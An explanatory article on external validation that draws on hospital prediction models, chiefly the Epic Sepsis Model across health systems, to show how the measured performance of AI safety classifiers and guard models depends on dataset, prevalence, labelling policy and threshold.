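# External validation of AI safety classifiers: what hospital prediction models show about performance on unseen data

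## How hospitals test prediction models and how developers test safety classifiers

External validation means testing a prediction model, without changing it, on data from a place, time or source not used to build it. Medical researchers do this because a model that ranks patients well at one hospital often ranks them less well at the next, or gives probabilities there that are too high or too low. AI developers have a similar problem with safety classifiers, which screen what people type into a chatbot and what the chatbot writes back. They often train a classifier on most of a public dataset and test it on the rest, but a high score on that test may not predict how well the classifier performs on data from somewhere else.

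A clinical prediction model is a formula or algorithm that estimates a patient's probability of having or developing a condition, using characteristics such as age, symptoms and blood pressure. One example in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) is the ISARIC 4C model, which estimates the risk that an adult with acute covid-19 will deteriorate. Researchers have published more than 600 prognostic models for covid-19 alone, but clinicians routinely use very few published prediction models. US hospitals widely adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, but it performed much worse in an outside test than its developer had reported.

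A safety classifier labels AI prompts or outputs as harmful or harmless, usually by comparing a score with a threshold. A guard model is a safety classifier that a developer builds by fine-tuning a language model (training it further on labelled examples) and then releases for others to use. Qwen (2025), the Alibaba team behind the Qwen3Guard family, describes guard models as filters that check both user prompts and model responses in real time.

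### How a safety classifier comes about

Developers start with a harm policy, which lists the kinds of content that count as harmful and gives guidelines on where the line falls in each. There is no standard policy. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) uses six categories for Meta's first guard model. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses fourteen, and *Aegis2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025), a corpus from Nvidia, uses twelve core categories and nine finer ones. The guidelines can be very specific. Under Meta's policy, for example, if a user expresses an intent to self-harm, any reply without links to health resources counts as harmful, even a wholly supportive one.

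The developers then need examples. Meta's team took the opening prompts from conversations that Anthropic had published and replaced the original replies with new ones from one of Meta's own Llama models. Members of Meta's red team, who normally attack the company's models to find weaknesses, labelled the results by category and as safe or unsafe. This gave 13,997 prompts and responses. Nvidia's team drew prompts from four existing collections and generated most of the answers with Mistral-7B-v0.1, a model that complied with many harmful requests. Twelve annotators labelled the data, with at least three judgements per item. They agreed about 74% of the time, and the majority vote became the label for the conversation. The finished dataset has 34,248 samples.

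Each developer then set aside part of its corpus for testing. Meta's team split its data at random, with three quarters for training and one quarter for evaluation. Nvidia's team held back 1,984 samples by stratified sampling, which draws at random while keeping the proportions of chosen groups fixed.

A trained classifier outputs a score. Llama Guard, for example, first outputs the word "safe" or "unsafe", and its score is the probability it assigns to "unsafe". Whoever deploys the classifier picks the threshold above which it flags an item. A lower threshold catches more harmful items but also flags more harmless ones.

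### Measuring performance

Suppose a classifier screens 10,000 prompts, of which 100 are harmful. It flags 90 of the harmful prompts and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones.

Its sensitivity is the share of harmful prompts that it flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Its specificity is the share of harmless prompts that it leaves alone, here 9,405 of 9,900, or 95%. Its positive predictive value (PPV), which computer scientists call precision, is the share of flagged prompts that really are harmful. It flagged 585 prompts and 90 of them were harmful, so the PPV is about 15%. These numbers hang together through prevalence, the share of all cases that are truly positive, here 1%:

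$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{prevalence} \times \text{sensitivity}}{\text{prevalence} \times \text{sensitivity} + (1 - \text{prevalence}) \times (1 - \text{specificity})}$$

The formula is Bayes' theorem applied to a test result, as *Prevalence threshold (ϕe) and the geometry of screening curves* shows. The numerator is the share of all prompts that are harmful and flagged, and the denominator adds the share that are harmless and flagged. With the numbers above, the formula gives 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0495), or 0.154.

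People often confuse sensitivity with PPV. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* uses the example of a blood test for prostate cancer that comes back positive in about 86% of men who have the disease. That 86% is the test's sensitivity. Its PPV, the share of men with a positive result who have cancer, may well be much lower if few of the men taking the test have the disease.

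PPV calculated from a balanced dataset can mislead in the same way. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes a prompt classifier whose developers assembled 15,568 harmful prompts and 15,000 benign ones, a prevalence of 51%. On that mix, the imaginary classifier above would have a PPV of 95% instead of 15%, with the same sensitivity and specificity. Medical researchers have this problem in studies that recruit one healthy person for every patient, and *Calculating Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values for Correlated Eye Data* advises against computing PPV directly from such studies. It is better to calculate PPV from the study's sensitivity and specificity and the real prevalence. This still assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same outside the study. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats them as stable for practical purposes but notes that they can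 change with prevalence. The assumption seems doubtful for safety classifiers, because harmful prompts may be much subtler on one product than on another.

Guard-model papers mostly report F1, the harmonic mean of sensitivity and PPV. Because PPV depends on prevalence, F1 does too. The imaginary classifier has an F1 of 0.26 at 1% prevalence and 0.92 on the balanced mix.

Discrimination is how well the scores rank positive cases above negative ones, whatever the threshold. The usual measure is the AUROC (also called the AUC or c-statistic), the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. For example, if two harmful prompts score 0.9 and 0.4 and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the harmful prompt scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random ranking gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

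A model can rank cases well and still give the wrong probabilities. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, and it takes at least two numbers to describe. The observed-to-expected ratio (O:E) compares the total number of events with the number predicted. If a model gives 1,000 patients an average risk of 5%, it predicts 50 events. If 40 happen, the ratio is 0.8, so the model overestimates risk. The calibration slope shows whether the predictions are spread too widely or too narrowly. To find it, a statistician converts each predicted probability p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and fits a logistic regression of the actual outcomes on the log-odds. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme. With a slope of 0.5 and no overall shift, cases with a predicted probability of 90% (odds of 9 to 1) turn out positive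 75% of the time (odds of 3 to 1), and cases at 10% turn out positive 25% of the time.

Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, describe a case where the measures give conflicting results. They tested a model of death within 30 days of a heart attack on 38,642 patients, 2,716 of whom died. The AUROC of 0.81 and O:E of 1.01 look excellent, but the calibration slope was only 0.72 because the model overestimated the risk of patients to whom it gave more than a 20% chance of dying. Riley and colleagues still think such a model could be useful, because treatment decisions are more likely to depend on risks of 5% to 10%, where calibration was very good, and a doctor would probably treat patients at high and very high risk the same way.

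### Internal and external validation

Internal validation tests a model on data from the same source as the development data. The simplest method is to split the data at random, build the model on one part, and test it on the other. In k-fold cross-validation, the developer divides the data into k groups (usually five or ten), builds a model on all but one, tests it on the group left out, and repeats until each group has been left out once. In bootstrapping, the developer draws many random samples from the data with replacement, rebuilds the model on each, and measures how much better each rebuilt model performs on its own sample than on the original data. The average difference estimates how much the original model's score on its development data overstates its performance on new data from the same source.

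All of these methods guard against overfitting, where a model fits chance patterns in its development data. Overfitting is a real danger in small samples. Collins and colleagues repeatedly drew samples from a trial of 20,207 trauma patients and used each one to build a model predicting death in hospital. In the smallest samples, the AUROC on the model's own development data ranged from 0.7 to just under 1, compared with 0.815 for the whole trial.

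They nonetheless criticize the random split, which many researchers consider a strength. In a small dataset, it leaves too little data both to build the model and to test it. In a very large one, there is hardly any overfitting to detect, so the test adds no new information. They also object to calling the two halves "independent" because, although no patient appears in both, both come from the same source.

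External validation tests a finished model on new data. Riley and colleagues stress that the model must be applied as its developers specified it, without refitting. The new data may come from the same place at a different time (temporal validation) or from a different place (geographic validation). A good result shows that the model's performance is reproducible if the new population and setting are similar to the original ones, and transportable if they differ. Internal validation also examines reproducibility, but it cannot examine transportability.

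Developers who have data from several places can use internal-external cross-validation, which leaves out one whole hospital, region or study at a time instead of a random group. The ISARIC 4C model's developers had data on 74,944 patients from nine regions of the UK. They built the model on eight regions at a time and tested it on the ninth, and the AUROC stayed between 0.75 and 0.77 each time. Developers of safety classifiers can do the same with datasets in place of regions, which is called leave-one-dataset-out testing.

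### Why performance varies between places

The ISARIC result is unusually consistent. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) give three reasons to expect variation.

Patient populations differ, even between hospitals with the same admission criteria. In a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres in seven countries, 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, against 10% elsewhere. The models tested had AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.95 at the cancer centres and 0.85 to 0.93 at the others. The AUROC also depends on how much patients within a population vary. When patients are much alike, their predicted risks are too, and the AUROC falls even if nothing is wrong with the model. Performance can vary widely between populations. Researchers tested one model of death from covid-19 on 24 cohorts from 16 countries and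 found a pooled O:E of 0.65. In a new cohort, the ratio would probably lie between 0.23 and 1.89, so the model might predict about four times as many deaths as occurred, or only about half as many.

Hospitals and clinicians also differ in how they measure predictors and outcomes. In data on 2,407 women with ovarian tumours, about 20% of the variation in whether a patient was recorded as using hormonal therapy was due to which clinician had examined her. Some clinicians asked more thoroughly than others, and they disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy. The reference standard, meaning the definition and procedure used to decide which cases count as truly positive, can be just as inconsistent. When seven expert radiologists labelled 100 chest X-rays for pneumonia, all seven agreed on only 52. More careful measurement at a new hospital does not necessarily improve a model's performance,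 because the model's weights were fitted to less careful measurements.

Populations and measurements also change over time. EuroSCORE, a model of death in hospital after heart surgery, predicted an average risk of 5.6% for British and Irish patients in 2001, when 4.1% died. In 2011 it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died. The ratio of observed to expected deaths (O:E) fell from 0.73 to 0.37, while the AUROC showed no steady decline. Calibration is usually more fragile than discrimination, and sometimes it can be restored by recalibration, which rescales the probabilities to fit local frequencies. Using a model can also make its predictions less accurate, because if doctors act on a high risk score and save the patient, the predicted death does not happen.

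Van Calster and colleagues conclude that no prediction model is ever permanently validated. One external study measures performance in one setting at one time, and even good results from dozens of places do not guarantee good results in the next. They recommend that researchers test promising models in many places, test them again locally before use, and keep monitoring them afterwards.

One rule of thumb is that an external validation test needs at least 100 to 200 cases in the smaller outcome class. For a safety classifier in ordinary use, that class is almost always harmful items. At 1% prevalence, someone would have to label 10,000 to 20,000 randomly chosen prompts to find that many harmful ones. Public corpora avoid this by oversampling harmful content, but single categories can still be very small. Meta's corpus for Llama Guard had 89 prompts about suicide and self-harm, so a random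 quarter of the corpus would contain about 22. If a classifier caught 90% of 22 prompts, the margin of error would be roughly 13 percentage points either way, compared with 6 points for 100 prompts and 4 for 200.

### What counts as a site for a safety classifier

In medicine, a site is a hospital, with its own patients and way of recording their data. The closest equivalent for a safety classifier is a dataset, a product or a user base. All three reasons that Van Calster and colleagues give have counterparts for safety classifiers.

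For a safety classifier, the population includes both whoever wrote the prompts and whichever model wrote the answers. *WildGuard* (2024) describes a training corpus of 86,759 items drawn from synthetic adversarial prompts, synthetic plain prompts, real conversations between users and chatbots, and existing items written by annotators. Ji and colleagues started from prompts that people had written to provoke a model, and generated the answers with one small model, Alpaca-7B. A classifier trained on their corpus learns from many Alpaca-7B answers, but may have to screen a chatbot whose answers were not in its training data.

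For safety classifiers, the counterpart of measurement in hospital models is the harm policy and the people who apply it. The "Qwen3Guard Technical Report" criticizes guard models and datasets for following different policies, which makes their labels conflict. Qwen3Guard sorts content into safe, unsafe and "controversial", and the user decides whether controversial items count as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). On ToxicChat, a dataset of prompts from real users, the largest version has an F1 of 68.9 out of 100 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On the first Aegis dataset, the same model does better in strict mode, with 91.4 compared with 76.0 in loose mode. Much of what looks like failure on an outside dataset can therefore be disagreement about what counts as unsafe.

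Testing on newer data also matters, perhaps more than in medicine. New chatbots write differently from old ones, and people who find out what a filter blocks will rephrase to get past it, which patients do not try to do with a sepsis alarm.

If datasets are sites, then a random split of one dataset is internal validation. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, give a clear picture of the difference. They trained the same prompt classifier three times, on a different public corpus each time, and tested every version on all three. The figures are F1 scores for the unsafe class:

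| Trained on | Tested on Aegis2.0 | Tested on WildGuardMix | Tested on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis2.0 | 88.0 | 82.9 | 70.4 |
| WildGuardMix | 82.3 | 88.9 | 69.3 |
| ToxicChat | 79.4 | 73.8 | 83.7 |

Each version scores highest on the corpus it was trained on. Because F1 depends on prevalence, it is fairer to compare scores within a column, where the test prompts stay the same and only the training corpus changes. In every column, the version trained on that column's corpus scores highest, by 6 to 15 points. The amount of training data cannot fully explain this, since ToxicChat has only about 10,000 samples, far fewer than the WildGuard corpus, and the version trained on it still leads by 14 points on ToxicChat prompts.

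A larger corpus gives a more precise estimate of a classifier's sensitivity on that corpus, but does not measure its sensitivity on other data. With 200 harmful test items, a measured sensitivity of 90% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. With 20,000, the margin is about 0.4 points. Whatever the size of the corpus, test items drawn from it at random share their prompt writers, answer-writing model, annotators and policy with the training items. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) makes the same point about official test splits, which let a classifier score well by exploiting patterns peculiar to a dataset.

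A dataset's row count can also be misleading. The larger version of BeaverTails has 333,963 labelled question-answer pairs, but these include repeated judgements of the same pairs. Only 99,734 pairs are distinct, and they come from 16,851 prompts. Splitting the rows at random would put most of the test prompts in the training set too, with different answers or the same ones.

Published results often mix the two kinds of test. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a classifier trained on WildGuard's training set and tested on prompts from five benchmarks. One benchmark is WildGuard's own test set, so that score is internal validation, while the other four come from other teams. An average over all five therefore combines internal and external validation.

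Collins and colleagues hold that an immediate external test may be unnecessary if the development dataset is large and represents the population in which people will use the model, and the internal validation was sound. A company that labelled a random sample of its own recent traffic by its own policy could make that argument for its own product, at least for a while. The argument is much harder to make for a public dataset of provocative prompts, or one with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. ToxicChat is more representative because its prompts come from real users, but they are all users of one service.

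## The Epic Sepsis Model across hospitals

Sepsis is a severe immune response to infection that can damage organs. About 1.7 million adults in the United States develop it each year and about 270,000 die of it, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care*. Patients are more likely to survive if treatment starts early, but sepsis in its first hours is hard to tell apart from other illnesses. Many hospitals therefore use software that searches patient records for signs of sepsis and alerts staff.

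*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes the Epic Sepsis Model as perhaps the most widely implemented machine learning model in health care. Many US hospitals use Epic Systems' electronic record software and can turn on the sepsis model within it. The Food and Drug Administration was not required to review the model before hospitals used it.

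Version 1 is a penalized logistic regression, which adds up weighted predictors and keeps the weights small to limit overfitting. Epic built it from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*. It scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes and raises an alert when the score reaches a threshold that the hospital chooses. Epic suggests one between 5 and 8. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reports that Epic's documentation gives an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 at three sites. By 2021, hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model.

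### The Michigan test

In June 2021, University of Michigan researchers published what they described as the first independent validation of the Epic Sepsis Model. They tested it on 38,455 adult hospitalizations at Michigan Medicine, the university's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 6.6%. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reported that the model's AUROC was 0.63, far below Epic's range.

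Michigan Medicine alerted staff at scores of 6 or more. At that threshold, the model flagged 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (a sensitivity of 33%) and missed the other 1,709. Its specificity was 83% and its PPV was 12%. It raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalizations, or nearly 7,000. Even if doctors responded only to a patient's first alert, they would have to evaluate about eight patients to find one with sepsis. The model also added little to what doctors already knew, since it flagged only 183 sepsis patients (7% of the total) who had not received antibiotics in time.

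Epic disputed the findings. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes a company statement arguing that a threshold of 6 was low and would suit a rapid response team that wants to flag many patients, and that hospitals need to tune the model before they use it. Epic also cited the 183 patients as evidence of the model's value, since doctors might otherwise have missed them. It told Pew Charitable Trusts in correspondence that the Michigan team had defined sepsis differently.

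The choice of threshold cannot explain an AUROC of 0.63. Recalibration would not have raised it either, because rescaling the scores leaves their order unchanged. Refitting the model's weights to Michigan's patients might have helped, but the hospital would then no longer have been testing the model Epic supplied.

The objection about definitions is stronger. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained that Epic's developers had counted patients as septic if the hospital billed for sepsis, and had set the onset at the point when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or lab work. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that billing codes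 define sepsis imprecisely and do not capture what matters to patients or hospitals.

### Nine more hospitals

One hospital could be unusual. In 2023, Patrick Lyons and colleagues published results for version 1 from more than 800,000 encounters at nine networked hospitals. Patel and colleagues later obtained the figures for each hospital:

| Hospital | Encounters | Sepsis rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
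| C | 172,929 | 4.0% | 0.72 |
| I | 34,065 | 4.8% | 0.72 |
| G | 40,571 | 5.2% | 0.66 |
| H | 33,958 | 6.5% | 0.60 |
| F | 54,206 | 7.2% | 0.69 |
| D | 64,154 | 7.7% | 0.69 |
| E | 74,963 | 8.2% | 0.70 |
| A | 233,875 | 12.0% | 0.54 |
| B | 97,996 | 12.1% | 0.56 |

Lyons and colleagues found that the model performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several health conditions, according to University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. They suggest that sepsis is harder to pick out among very sick patients, who have abnormal vital signs and lab results for other reasons. That would be an effect of case mix, because prevalence alone does not change the AUROC. But the evidence for the link with sepsis rates is thin because it comes mostly from hospitals A and B. Among the other seven, the sepsis rate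 and the AUROC are only weakly related.

Patel and colleagues combined these nine results with two from Michigan and got a pooled AUROC of 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70). None of the eleven results reached 0.76, the bottom of Epic's range. The two Michigan studies cover overlapping dates, so some patients probably count twice, but this hardly affects the pooled AUROC because both studies' results were close to it.

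The heterogeneity (I²) was 99.7%, which means that nearly all of the variation between results went beyond what chance would produce in samples of that size. With tens of thousands of encounters at each hospital, chance produces very little variation, so I² would be close to 100% even if the hospitals differed only moderately. The spread of the AUROCs is more informative. A rough calculation from the eleven values suggests that the AUROC at another hospital would probably lie between 0.50, which is no better than chance, and 0.80, which is about what Epic reported.

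### Suspected causes

Version 1 uses antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so a score that rises after the order mostly reflects that suspicion, a problem machine learning researchers call label leakage.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra et al., 2024) measured how much the model's performance depends on when its scores are taken. The study covered 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis, and used each patient's highest score up to a cut-off. The AUROC was 0.87 with all scores until discharge, including those from after the patient had met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.62 with only scores from before the patient met the criteria. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, after also excluding scores from after the first sign that clinicians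 suspected sepsis (an order for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test). Across the three cut-offs, sensitivity at a threshold of 6 fell from 79% to 38% to 20%. The last cut-off matters most for a warning system. In 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians had placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the criteria.

Part of the drop occurs because there is less data to predict from early in a hospital stay. The median sepsis patient had 22 orders on record at the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 on meeting the sepsis criteria. To separate this effect from that of relying on clinicians' orders, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09 between the same two cut-offs, from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell by 0.15. If the simple model's drop reflects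 how much harder early prediction is, the remaining 0.06 or so may be due to the Epic model's reliance on what clinicians had ordered.

Billing codes may have made matters worse, because departments and hospitals bill differently and a model fitted to the codes partly learns local billing habits. Because sepsis onset was defined as the time the clinician intervened, the model also learns to predict when clinicians will recognize sepsis, which is of little help with the cases they miss. The best result for version 1 that Dutta and colleagues cite, an AUROC of 0.83, comes from a study that defined sepsis by diagnosis codes. That is consistent with the model predicting coded sepsis better than sepsis defined by clinical criteria.

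Three health systems is also a small number for developing a model that hundreds of hospitals will use. The weights may have fitted those systems' patients and routines and suited other hospitals less well. This is plausible, but none of these studies isolates the effect, which would require retraining version 1 on more hospitals and keeping everything else the same.

### Version 2

Epic released a new version in 2022, a gradient-boosted tree model, which adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. Hospitals can tune it on their own past patients. Epic also replaced its definition of sepsis with Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition. The company told Becker's Hospital Review in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022) that this definition had not existed when it developed the first model. Under Sepsis-3, a patient has sepsis if organ function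 deteriorates by at least two points on a standard scale around the time of a suspected infection. Researchers usually infer that an infection was suspected from a culture order together with antibiotics in the patient's record.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 at four health systems, on 227,091 encounters recorded just after each system had switched to it. Each system had first tuned the model on its own historical data. To compare them fairly, the researchers found the threshold at each one that gave a sensitivity of 60%:

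| Health system | Sepsis rate | AUROC | Threshold for 60% sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare (Atlanta) | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 96% | 20% |

The PPVs follow from the other columns by Bayes' theorem. For Michigan:

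$$\text{PPV} = \frac{0.041 \times 0.60}{0.041 \times 0.60 + 0.959 \times 0.17} = \frac{0.0246}{0.1876} \approx 0.13$$

MetroHealth has the best AUROC and specificity, but Oregon has a higher PPV because sepsis is more than three times as common there. Hospital managers who looked only at PPV would wrongly conclude that the model ranks patients better at Oregon than at MetroHealth.

The calculation works only with a sepsis rate of 4.1%. Michigan's rate was 5.9%, which would give a PPV of 18%. Epic advises against relying on scores from a patient's first hour before a complete blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without one. This removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. The sensitivity of 60% therefore applies only to the remaining cases. Across all sepsis cases, the model gave a usable warning in about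 42% at Michigan (60% of 70%) and about 54% at Emory.

Version 2 did better than version 1 at every site. Wong and colleagues ran version 1 in the background on the same patients, and it had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a PPV of 7% to 14%. Version 2 also seems to depend less on clinicians having already spotted sepsis. When the researchers used only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, its AUROC fell by 0.01 to 0.03. Dutta and colleagues found a larger drop at Mass General Brigham, a health system in the Boston area, from 0.89 to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first lactate order.

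It is harder to tell why version 2 is better, because Epic changed the algorithm and the sepsis definition and added local tuning at the same time. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 without local tuning on 31,951 hospitalizations at Tufts Medicine, also in the Boston area. They got an AUROC of 0.86, in the middle of the range for the four tuned versions. Local tuning may therefore account for less of the improvement than one might think, although a proper test would compare the tuned and untuned versions on the same patients.

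The studies also covered different populations. The 2021 Michigan study included only patients admitted to the hospital, while Wong and colleagues included everyone evaluated in the emergency department. Many emergency patients go home within hours, and the model can easily rank them below patients with sepsis. At Mass General Brigham, two thirds of encounters ended in discharge from the emergency department. The AUROC was 0.89 over all encounters, but only 0.75 among patients whom the emergency department admitted to the hospital. The difference between 0.63 in 2021 and 0.82 in 2026 should therefore not be credited entirely to the new model.

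Case mix probably also explains much of the variation between the four systems. At Emory and MetroHealth, the median stay was about five hours, and most sepsis cases began in the emergency department (72% and 60%). At Michigan and Oregon, which contributed only large referral hospitals, stays were longer and most sepsis began later. Wong and colleagues suspect that the model is better at detecting infections patients arrive with than infections that develop in the hospital. Earlier research also found hospital-acquired infections harder to predict.

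### Copying a threshold

A hospital that adopts version 2 has to choose a threshold, and one copied from a hospital where the model works well may miss more cases than intended. The threshold that catches 60% of cases is 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. If Michigan used Emory's threshold, it would miss every sepsis patient whose highest score was between 14 and 36, and its sensitivity would fall below 60%. The staff might not notice, because they would see fewer false alarms but not the missed cases.

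Copying the threshold in the other direction has the opposite effect. Suppose MetroHealth used Michigan's threshold of 14, and its specificity fell from 96% to Michigan's 83%. The size of that drop is hypothetical, but a lower threshold would certainly reduce specificity. MetroHealth had about 102,000 encounters without sepsis in roughly a year, so the number of patients flagged in error would rise from about 4,000 to about 17,000. Its PPV would fall from 20% to below 10%, even if the lower threshold caught all 1,850 sepsis cases.

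According to Tuttle and colleagues, Epic suggests a threshold of 25 as a starting point for evaluating version 2, but this does not solve the problem. At Michigan, a threshold of 25 would catch fewer than 60% of cases. At the other three systems, it would catch more cases but produce more false alarms than the table shows.

Thresholds fail to transfer because the scores are not probabilities. Dutta and colleagues point out that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis. Each health system in Wong's study also ran its own tuned version, so a score of 30 at Emory and a score of 30 at Michigan came from different models. Even with identical models, the scores of septic patients would differ between a hospital where most of them arrive through the emergency department with sepsis and one where most develop it on the wards. A hospital that wants a sensitivity of 60% has to find the threshold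 with its own labelled patients.

### Changing the result without changing the model

Some of the variation in published results comes from how studies define sepsis rather than from the model or the patients, as Dutta and colleagues showed. They trained version 2 of the model on about 250,000 encounters at Mass General Brigham from early 2023, then ran it on 198,494 encounters from 2024, recording the scores without showing them to clinicians. They evaluated the same predictions against three definitions: Sepsis-3, the CDC's surveillance definition, and one based on Medicare's quality measure.

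| Definition | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare-based | 2,366 (1.2%) | 0.94 |
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 (2.9%) | 0.89 |
| CDC surveillance | 3,881 (2.0%) | 0.85 |

The model's AUROC was highest for the Medicare-based definition, although its developers had trained it on Sepsis-3. But at the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity, its PPV was lower for the Medicare-based definition (6.8%) than for Sepsis-3 (11.4%), largely because fewer than half as many patients met the Medicare-based criteria. The AUROC varied by 0.09 depending on the definition. Epic's reported range for version 1 was 0.13 to 0.20 above Michigan's result, so different definitions could plausibly explain a good part of that gap. The comparison is loose because it applies a result for version 2 to version 1.

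Even studies that use "Sepsis-3" can define the outcome differently. Wong and colleagues measured organ dysfunction with the full scale, which includes lab results, while Tuttle and colleagues used a quick version of it. Wong and colleagues set the onset at the time the patient first met all the criteria, while Dutta and colleagues set it at the time of the culture or antibiotics. A later onset allows more time for data to accumulate and for the model to raise an alert.

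Researchers must also decide whether to evaluate the model by patient or by individual score. A patient who stays for four days gets nearly 400 scores. In a patient-level analysis, researchers reduce these to one number, usually the highest score, and check whether the model ever flagged a patient who later developed sepsis. In a prediction-level analysis, they check whether sepsis followed each score within a set number of hours.

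Tuttle and colleagues did both at Tufts, where 1,049 of the 31,951 hospitalizations involved sepsis. For the patient-level analysis, they used the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. For the prediction-level analysis, they started two hours after admission. Each hour, they took the highest score from the past two hours and checked whether sepsis occurred in the next eight. They then averaged the results over the hours, giving more weight to hours with more patients. With a threshold of 25 for alerts, the results were:

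| Analysis | AUROC | PPV | False alerts per true alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient level | 0.86 | 14.5% | 6 |
| Prediction level | 0.62 | 4% | 24 |

They think the patient-level result is too optimistic, because the analysis uses the time sepsis began to decide which scores count. If the model raises five false alarms about a patient on Monday and the patient develops sepsis on Thursday, the analysis ignores Monday's alarms. Patients without sepsis also had short stays (a median of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for those with sepsis), which left little time for false alarms.

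The prediction-level result has problems too. It depends on the chosen time windows, and because the researchers calculated performance hour by hour, they compared only patients still in the hospital at the same hour, when many of the healthiest had already gone home. Other teams found much smaller gaps between prediction-level and patient-level results. In Wong's study, with a 12-hour window, the prediction-level AUROC was 0.75 to 0.85, only 0.04 to 0.07 below the patient-level figure at each site. The AUROC of 0.62 at Tufts therefore seems to reflect its method or patients as well as the general difference between the two analyses.

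The better analysis depends on how the hospital uses the scores. The patient-level figures are closer to what staff experience if a high score puts a patient on a watchlist for the rest of the stay, while the prediction-level figures are more relevant if every high score interrupts a nurse. Many hospitals mute repeat alerts to keep the interruptions bearable. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated this by silencing each patient's alerts for eight hours after the first, the AUROC fell to 0.53. They suspect that early false alarms silenced later alerts that would have been useful.

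### Should local testing replace external validation?

Results like these have led some researchers to stop treating external validation as the final test of a model. *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023) argues that people treat a model as safe and reliable everywhere once it has passed a test on one or two outside datasets. Researchers often choose those datasets because they are available, and the datasets may not represent the hospitals that will use the model.

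Youssef and colleagues also question whether a model should work equally well everywhere, and would want to know how a readmission model could do so in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai. Many models use operational inputs, such as antibiotic orders, which reflect how a hospital delivers care as well as how sick its patients are, and hospitals differ in how readily they prescribe antibiotics. External validation also cannot show whether a model is useful, because that depends on what local staff do with its output.

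Van Calster and colleagues want local tests as well as tests in many other places, but Youssef and colleagues want local tests instead. They propose that a hospital first run the model on historical records, then run it silently on current patients and compare its output with what happened. The hospital would then tune the model on data from the silent period, switch it on, and repeat the test at intervals. Software companies already monitor and update machine learning models in this way. Youssef and colleagues see Epic's decision to tune its sepsis model to each hospital as a step toward this approach.

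The results for version 2 support much of this argument. Nobody could have predicted Michigan's threshold of 14 from the other three systems, or known without local data that the rule about blood counts would leave 30% of its sepsis cases without a reliable score. Wong and colleagues recommend that every hospital validate the model locally. Each system in their study tuned the model on its past patients and then tested it on later ones. In the terms used for other clinical models, this is temporal validation of four related models, so the study is closer to the proposal than to the usual idea of external validation.

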